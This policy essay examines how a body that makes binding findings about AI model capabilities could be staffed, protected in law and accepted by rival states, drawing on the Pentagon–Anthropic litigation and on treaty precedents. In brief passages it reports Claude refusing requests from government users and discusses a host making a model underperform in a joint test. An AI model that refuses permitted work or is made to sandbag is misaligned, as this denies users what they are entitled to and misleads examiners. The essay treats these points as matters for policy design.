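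Staff who join from a developer should sell their shares in it and stay out of its cases for at least two years. A team of 20 with six people from OpenAI and six from Anthropic would still have 14 to examine either company, but a team of four might have nobody left with the right skills. One national body is therefore easier to staff than several competing ones, which is another difficulty for the private verifiers proposed in Congress.

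Secondment, in which an employer lends someone for a year or two, brings in current skills without permanently raising the body's salaries. But secondees may favour the employer they expect to return to. In 2013 a committee of British MPs criticised the big accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help write tax laws, then advising clients on how to use those laws to pay less tax. Universities, hospitals and cybersecurity firms would be safer sources of secondees, provided they did not depend on developers' money. Developers could lend engineers to explain how to run their models, but those engineers should have no part in grading the models.

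### Signs of capture that outsiders can check

A captured body may follow every rule on appointments and still favour the developers. Anyone with the readings from Gujarat's old audits could have seen signs of bias, because so many fell just below the limit. If a determining body publishes its scores, outsiders can check them in the same way. For example, if the threshold is 50 per cent, 12 models might score just below it over several years and two just above. If each side were equally likely, a split at least this favourable to developers would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Developers might also produce this split by holding their models just under the threshold, so the next step would be to have another team retest some of the 12.

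*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to organisations that write standards for companies, asks them to publish who funds them, how much each funder gives and on what conditions. It also opposes letting industry choose the members who are supposed to represent everyone else, and warns that vague categories can hide commercial interests. For example, a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grant should not fill a seat reserved for independent experts.

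Outsiders can also track how many examiners leave to work for a developer, how long seats stay empty, and whether the budget shrinks after an unwelcome finding. Any of these can have an innocent cause, so a pattern over several years is better evidence than a single resignation or cut. Inaction is harder to notice because it produces no findings to criticise. If the body had to publish when each model met a screening condition and when it opened a case on that model, anyone could see which models it had not investigated.

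## Constitutional limits on independent bodies

In the United States, the president could probably dismiss members of the determining body for a finding he disliked. Nine-year terms and statutory protection from removal would not help if the courts held that protection unconstitutional. The Constitution also limits Congress's power to delegate decisions, especially to private organisations. In the European Union, the main obstacle is a rule against giving experts too much discretion.

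### Dismissing the members

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president but does not mention dismissing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because he is responsible for the people who carry out the laws for him. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Court upheld a law that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, because it considered the FTC's work closer to a legislature's or a court's than to the president's.

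Congress gave dozens of agencies similar protection, but the Court later narrowed the exception. In 2010, for example, it let the Securities and Exchange Commission dismiss members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board at will, though it left the board and its levy in place.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging misconduct, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to do so. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority classed all three as executive power. It argued that voters can hold a president responsible only for officials he can remove. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal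 Protections* (2026), the dissenters replied that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

By ruling that a particular developer needs a licence, the body would also be deciding a case against that company. If its members were federal officials, the president could very probably dismiss them at will.

The majority left some exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve because of its historical link to the early national banks. An AI body has no comparable history. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to keep an injunction that protects Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, from dismissal while her lawsuit continues, according to Ballotpedia. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called this a narrow ruling about her chance to argue her case.

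The Court also noted that bodies that only investigate and inform might not be exercising executive power. Members of an advisory institute therefore have a better chance of keeping their protection from removal than members of a body that makes binding findings. The Court did not decide whether judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court, who serve fixed terms, can keep theirs.

Ordinary federal judges are the safest choice, because the Constitution gives them life tenure. A law could require the government to bring its test results to a federal court, which would appoint its own technical expert and make the finding. But this would be slower, and the president's officials could decline to bring a case.

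Congress can still shape how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. Agencies often reserve seats for the party out of power, so a supermajority rule can force the president's appointees to win the support of at least one member from that party. A president who can dismiss all of those members can avoid this constraint, unless the remaining members are too few for a quorum. In that case the body can't make findings, which the president may find equally acceptable.

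*Slaughter* does not apply to state governments. California's constitution, for instance, lets the legislature remove a member of the state's utilities commission for incompetence, neglect or corruption, but only by a two-thirds vote in each house. A state could protect an AI body the same way, though Congress could override the state's AI law.

### Handing over the decision

Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld by 6–3 a system in which telecoms companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. Congress had set no maximum for the payments, but the majority found enough guidance in the law's description of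 which services the fund should support and whom it should help.

A law that requires a licence for models that can take control of three of ten specified test networks would easily pass this test. A law covering "any model the body considers unsafe" would be more open to challenge, although the Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest".

Congress can also make a rule take effect when someone finds that a stated condition exists. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose own tariffs he found unfair. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided what would follow from the finding. A capability threshold works the same way, and whether a model broke into a network is a more factual question than whether a tariff is fair.

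### Giving the decision to a private body

Private organisations face stricter limits. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a public commission approved or changed them.

The modern test case is a private authority that Congress put in charge of national horse racing rules on doping and racecourse safety in 2020. The FTC had to approve the authority's rules if they were consistent with the law, even if it thought them unwise. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the private authority made the final decisions on policy. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, and three appeals courts, including the one in New Orleans, accepted the rulemaking part but split over enforcement.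 The New Orleans court objected that the authority could investigate and sue people without the FTC's prior agreement, while the other two thought the FTC's power to write rules on enforcement gave it enough control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

The Court allowed a private company to calculate how much the telecoms fund needs because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the final decision. A private laboratory could therefore test AI models and recommend a finding, as long as a public official could change it. A law that made the laboratory's finding final would probably be unconstitutional. The provisions for private verifiers in the bills before Congress might be too, if the regulator could not correct the verifiers' findings.

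### Who decides what the law means

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Suppose a law covers models that can break into a network "without human help", and an examiner tests a model in a harness that human engineers wrote. A judge would decide whether the harness counts as help, giving the determining body's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

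Under the decision, judges still defer to an agency on facts, such as how many networks the model broke into. Congress can also expressly authorise an agency to define a term. The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The AI law should therefore define the capability itself and expressly let the test committee define technical terms such as "harness" and "attempt".

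### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If the president controls whoever makes a finding, the courts become the main protection against findings that serve the government's own interests. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about one such finding, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic the previous autumn to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree or face the designation. He also threatened to do the opposite, by declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military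 contractors could not do any business with it. The Pentagon completed the formal designation in early March.

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), decided on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she held that open disagreement over a contract did not meet that definition.

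Her account of how the Pentagon reached its finding is damaging. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

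On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute behind that designation is broader, because it covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. He also held that prompt notice after the decision was enough.

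The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings conflict partly because they involve different statutes, but the judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive and how much Claude's refusals mattered. In California, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

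The government argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur.

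Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the broader statute has stayed in force throughout. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

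A neutral examiner could have prevented some of this. Whether Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems is a factual question, and the Pentagon's answer changed within a week of reaching court. But the examiner could not have settled the main dispute, which was whether a supplier may refuse a use that the government considers lawful. The Pentagon also did not measure Claude's abilities against a threshold. The case is therefore good evidence that an official with a stake in the answer should not write the assessment, but weak evidence of how judges would treat a capability finding backed by hundreds of test results.

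### Experts and the Commission in Europe

The European rule on delegating powers comes from a 1950s dispute over scrap metal. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies run a fund that evened out scrap prices. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the bill it received. In 1958 the Community's court ruled that the executive could delegate only clearly defined powers whose use judges could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy to people the treaty had not chosen.

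The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) during an emergency. Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion. The court upheld the power because the agency could use it only against cross-border threats to financial markets or stability that national regulators had not adequately addressed. The agency also had to consult other bodies, and its bans were temporary. So an EU agency can make binding decisions that call for expert judgement if the law sets tight enough conditions.

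An EU agency could probably lawfully decide whether a model can take over three of ten test networks. Deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk" under the AI Act takes much more judgement, because the Act lists criteria for designation without fixing their weights. Giving that judgement to the Act's scientific panel would invite a challenge under *Meroni*, so it is safer for the panel to send alerts and the Commission to designate models. Governments may also have preferred to leave the decision to the Commission because it has large commercial effects and they know how to lobby the Commission.

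EU medicines law shows that experts can have great influence without making the final decision. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug, and the Commission decides whether to authorise it across the EU. If the Commission departs from their opinion, it must explain why in detail.

### Drafting within the limits

An American law could use the same division of work. A private institute would test the model and make a finding, and a public official would adopt or reject it:

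> (1) The Institute must test each model submitted under this Act and send the Secretary a finding on whether the model meets the definition in the Schedule. (2) Within ten days the Secretary must adopt, change or reject the finding, relying only on evidence in the Institute's file, and must publish reasons. (3) If the Secretary does not act in time, the finding takes effect as the Secretary's own decision. (4) A developer must obtain a licence before releasing a model that meets the definition. (5) The Secretary may not consider the costs or benefits of a licence when deciding whether a model meets the definition.

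The president could dismiss the Secretary, so the design would not conflict with *Slaughter*. The Secretary's power to change the finding should satisfy the courts in the horse-racing cases. The institute would hire its own examiners, whom the president could not dismiss. Paragraph 3 keeps an official from blocking a finding by ignoring it. The telecoms fund has a similar rule, under which the private company's figures take effect if the FCC does not act within 14 days.

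The drawback is that the finding would no longer bind the government. A Secretary under pressure from the president could reject it, but would have to explain what was wrong with the tests, and a court could compare the explanation with the file. A court in California made that kind of comparison with Michael's memo and found the memo poorly supported.

Federal courts would hear a challenge to a finding only from someone who has suffered or faces a concrete injury. A developer could therefore challenge a high finding, but a campaign group that merely disagreed with a low one could not. A public advocate might be barred from court for the same reason, but the law could still let the advocate appeal to the expert review panel before the finding reached the Secretary.

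Congress could also fix the legal consequence in the statute and leave only a factual question to decide, as paragraphs 4 and 5 do. This does not protect anyone from dismissal, but it leaves less room for political pressure. An official who wanted a different result would have to dispute how many networks the model broke into, rather than just give more weight to innovation. The consequence should be a licence requirement, not an automatic fine, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud are entitled to a jury.

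An American official's decision to adopt the finding matters even more if the examiner is foreign or international. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that American courts could not enforce as law a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members limiting American use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. It ruled this way partly because letting an international body make such law would raise serious constitutional problems.

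## Getting rival states to accept findings

A developer has to obey the courts of the country where it works, but no court has that kind of power over the United States or China. A foreign finding about an American or Chinese model binds that country's government only if it agreed in advance to accept the finding and then keeps its word.

### Why states resist

A model that can break into foreign networks is useful to an intelligence agency, and rivals would learn from a finding how good it was. Governments therefore tend to leave such systems out of their agreements. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU have signed, does not cover national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems.

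Inspectors can spy on the states they inspect. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. AI inspectors would be even harder to trust, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, whereas an inspector who memorises the layout of a missile factory still doesn't have a missile.

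Rivals also start from unequal positions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries had to stop at the same level of capability, the United States would get there first and lose its lead as China caught up, whereas a freeze at current levels would keep China behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

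Finally, governments want to be able to leave an AI treaty. Finke argues that they will be more willing to sign one that allows withdrawal, because their view of the risks may change quickly. But a government can also withdraw after a finding it dislikes.

### Where the main governments stood in late 2026

The United States opposes global regulation of AI but makes narrow deals with China. In September, President Trump told the UN that his country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). He repeated this in Shenzhen on 19 November but added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). In June, a senior State Department official had urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies instead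 (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

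*Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In 2025 China's premier proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither amounts to agreeing to let foreigners test a Chinese model, and China has a veto in the UN Security Council. The EU already makes findings about foreign companies' models, because the AI Act covers any model sold there, but it has not offered to let an outside body make those findings for it.

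Britain has the most specific plan. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

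The third guardrail comes closest to a finding but, like the White House accord, it concerns a company's risk management rather than what its model can do. The announcement includes no capability threshold, no body to apply one and no legal consequence. Britain also wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so a slow negotiation could delay both.

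### The Indus: a binding finding and a suspended treaty

India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, accepted a neutral engineer's binding decision in 2007. Their Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives Pakistan most of the water from three rivers but lets India build hydroelectric dams on them within detailed design limits. Either country can refer an unresolved technical question to a neutral expert, whom the World Bank appoints if the two cannot agree on one. The expert's decision is final and binding. Legal disputes go to a court of arbitration.

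In 2005 Pakistan asked for an expert to examine Baglihar, a dam India was building on the Chenab river. Pakistan feared that India could use its gates to hold back water or release a flood. Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, let India keep the gates because the reservoir would otherwise fill with sediment. But he made India lower the dam by 1.5 metres, raise the power station's water intakes by three metres, and cut the reservoir's working storage from 37.5 to 32.56 million cubic metres. Both governments claimed victory and accepted the decision.

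It helped that Lafitte had a narrow question, measurable quantities and room to give each side something. A body making a yes-or-no finding on an AI model has the first two advantages but not the third. Lafitte's decision also settled less than India had hoped. In 2013 a court of arbitration considering another Indian dam held that the Baglihar decision bound the parties only on Baglihar, and it took a stricter view of how India could flush out sediment.

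In 2016 the two countries disagreed about two more dams. India asked for an expert and Pakistan for a court. The World Bank held up both requests for years, then let both go ahead in 2022, but India boycotted the court. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The day after the attack, India declared the treaty "in abeyance", although no clause in it lets one side suspend it.

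That June, the court ruled that India's declaration did not end the court's authority, and in August it issued a general interpretation of the design limits. India rejected both rulings. It also stopped taking part in the neutral expert's case, which it had requested, and the expert held meetings in Vienna without India that November. In January 2026 the court ordered India to hand over operating records from its dams.

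India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty over a terrorist attack unrelated to dams, not over an unwelcome finding. An AI treaty would face the same danger, since a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end cooperation on testing. The AI treaty can let a case continue in one party's absence, as the Indus proceedings have, but the examiner still wouldn't have that party's model.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

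Inspectors from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reported in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The agency's Board of Governors waited until September 2005 to find Iran in breach of its obligations, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate. The Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, and reported Iran to the Security Council five months later. Iran then stopped allowing the more intrusive inspections it had accepted voluntarily and resumed enriching uranium. The Council began imposing sanctions in December 2006.

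A 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment and gave inspectors more access in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, even though inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

On 31 May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach again, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June.

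Iran suspended cooperation in July, accusing the agency of preparing the way for the attack. It agreed in September to let inspections resume, but cancelled the agreement in November after the Board demanded information about the bombed sites and the uranium. Inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

The agency therefore knew less after its finding than before, though the bombing probably did more damage to cooperation than the vote. The 2018 withdrawal is just as discouraging, because it gave Iran little reason to think that a favourable finding would protect it. An AI treaty should promise a state a benefit for a finding of low capability, such as continued access to chips, and make it hard for other members to withdraw that benefit while the finding stands.

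### Syria and the chemical weapons investigators

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could at first establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

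Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017. Two days later the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, which ended on 17 November.

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have no vetoes and can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 Britain proposed that the organisation's staff should identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, and the members agreed by 82 votes to 24. Russia objected that only the UN Security Council could give anyone that power. The team set up to do this published its first report in 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

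A determining body for AI should likewise get its authority from a vote in which no single government has a veto. But the OPCW's members already had a treaty with almost universal membership and a voting rule that Russia had accepted years before having any reason to fear it. No such treaty exists for AI yet. The OPCW vote also restored only the ability to make findings. UN-wide sanctions would still have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia could veto them.

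### Treaty proposals that need a finding

Most proposed AI treaties start with a limit on training compute, a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Several of these proposals then rely on someone to judge the model itself.

| Proposal | What limits a developer | Who decides |
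|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) | A model shows dangerous capabilities in tests | The developer, or an auditor that several developers share |
| Certifying countries (Trager and others, 2023) | A country fails to enforce international safety standards | A new international organisation |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits find unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | A network of national AI safety institutes |
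| Compute limit with a later exit (Finke) | A cap on training compute, until safety conditions are met | A new organisation proposes the conditions and the member states agree to them |

Letting safety institutes pause development would give the decision to people who can test models. But each institute answers to its own government, so Chinese and American institutes might vote against each other. Defining "unacceptable risk" is also partly a policy choice, which governments should make themselves before the institutes test anything.

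*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes halting training above a compute limit and using broad capability tests only to revise that limit. If a new model matched the previous best with less compute, an expert panel could lower the limit. Governments would still have to accept a finding about capabilities, because the panel would judge which models were equally capable.

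Finke expects governments to resist an expert council that judges the overall risk from AI. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and either might be more cautious than the experts. He suggests giving the council narrower questions, which is another reason to begin with narrow capabilities, such as breaking into a test network.

### Leaving the treaty

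Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the treaty's limits, and the member states would have to agree to them. If they did not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government that wanted the limits to end could therefore reject every condition and then refuse an extension. Finke also suggests a variation in which the agreement of only some members could be enough.

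A member could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty obtaining enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members tied to the limit while the outsider overtook them. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

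Four months' notice, however, is short for the remaining members, given the pace of recent model releases. A government could also build its data centres before giving notice, and it could easily find the reasons it must give for leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, partly over an IAEA resolution, and many members still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid.

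The treaty could at least state that an unwelcome finding is not an extraordinary event, and that the body will finish any case it opened before a member gave notice of withdrawal. The second rule has a precedent. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, after the court's prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The court kept its authority over earlier events, and Philippine police arrested Duterte on its warrant in March 2025. But the rule led to an arrest only after the government had changed and the new president had fallen out with Duterte's family.

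### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They publish a yearly report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can also issue shorter briefs.

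The UN's scientific panel on AI may not consider military uses. It has no right to test models or see developers' records, and its reports are not binding. It could usefully assess whether a type of test measures what its designers intend, but it cannot rule that a particular model has crossed a threshold. Despite these limits, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China and most of America's European allies in favour.

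### Possible ways round the obstacles

A few willing states could go first. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and says Britain should help. Such countries could agree to accept one body's findings about every model sold in their markets, as some WTO members have arranged their own trade appeals. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, draws on a Politico report and describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing".

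The objection is that nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the coalition could keep a model out of its own hospitals and banks but could not stop anyone from training it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) accepts that guardrails against losing control of AI need both the US and China to take part. Still, the coalition would train examiners and show whether its members accept findings against their own companies, which nobody knows yet.

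Members could put pressure on outsiders by tying findings to trade. Trager and his colleagues propose that certified countries refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Access to a large market gives a developer a reason to cooperate, but a government may prefer to accept trade penalties, as the EU did when it kept its ban on hormone-treated beef.

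Withholding chips would be an awkward way to enforce the body's findings because one of the rival states has most of the computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The threat would frighten most countries but not the United States, which has the most capable models, and China would see the body as an instrument of American export policy. Export controls are also only partly effective. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced NVIDIA chips in about seven months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong model despite the restrictions.

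Joint testing teams are one way to deal with mistrust, and the Cold War provides a close parallel. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding this limit, but scientists disagreed about how to work out an explosion's size from its seismic waves. In 1988 each country took its own instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Two years later both ratified the treaty, with new rules for verifying it.

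Argentina and Brazil have gone further by inspecting each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s. Brazil has also shown how to limit what inspectors learn. In 2004 it put panels around its centrifuges, and the IAEA agreed to monitor the material going in and out instead.

An AI version might have Chinese examiners bring secret tasks to a secure room in the United States, where American engineers would run the model on them. The examiners would see the results but never hold the weights. The host would have a reason to make the model underperform, so the examiners would need to choose the harness. A record of the weights' digital fingerprint would help show that the host had not substituted a weaker model. A model is harder to measure than an explosion because the result depends on how well its capabilities are elicited. The examiners would also learn more about how to elicit them, and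 some of that knowledge would improve their own country's models.

If governments will not allow even this, they might let others measure how much computing they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips. Cloud companies' billing records and measurements of electricity use can already reveal large clusters. But the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, are the least developed. Designing them could take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely enough could take another four. By then, chip-making may be spread across too many companies for governments to insist on these tools.

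Ansari asks only for meters that show when somebody has interfered, as the IAEA's seals do, not for ones that nobody can defeat. False alarms would still be a problem. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests. Suppose it classifies both AI training and other work correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a country runs 2,000 large computing jobs a year, of which 20 are AI training. The software would flag 19 of the 20, but also 99 of the other 1,980. Inspectors would have to investigate 118 jobs to find the 19. A government hiding its training would also try to make it look like other work, such as weather forecasting.

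Compute is only a proxy for capability, so counting it would work best as a screen. If one state did a large training run without declaring it, the other would have the right to ask for a joint test.

### Whether a great power would ever be bound

Sceptics think no great power will obey a finding that threatens its security, even if a treaty makes it binding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. Finke, who favours a treaty, assumes that breaking it would harm a country mainly by damaging its reputation.

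Great powers have accepted some findings. The United States dropped its tariffs on imported steel in December 2003 after losing at the World Trade Organization. The EU was ready to tax about $2 billion of American exports in return, so keeping the tariffs would have cost the United States more than dropping them. From 1988, Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into their missile bases, with each side getting the same access it gave.

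A finding that forced a country to stop training its best model would fail both tests, especially for whichever country was ahead. A finding that required a government to protect a model against theft would require a much smaller sacrifice, and each power has its own reasons to want the other's most dangerous models kept away from criminals. The United States and China could start with this kind of finding, using joint tests and a duty to report the result through the incident channel they agreed to set up in September. The finding would be binding but its consequences modest, and both governments would gain some experience of accepting results they did not choose.
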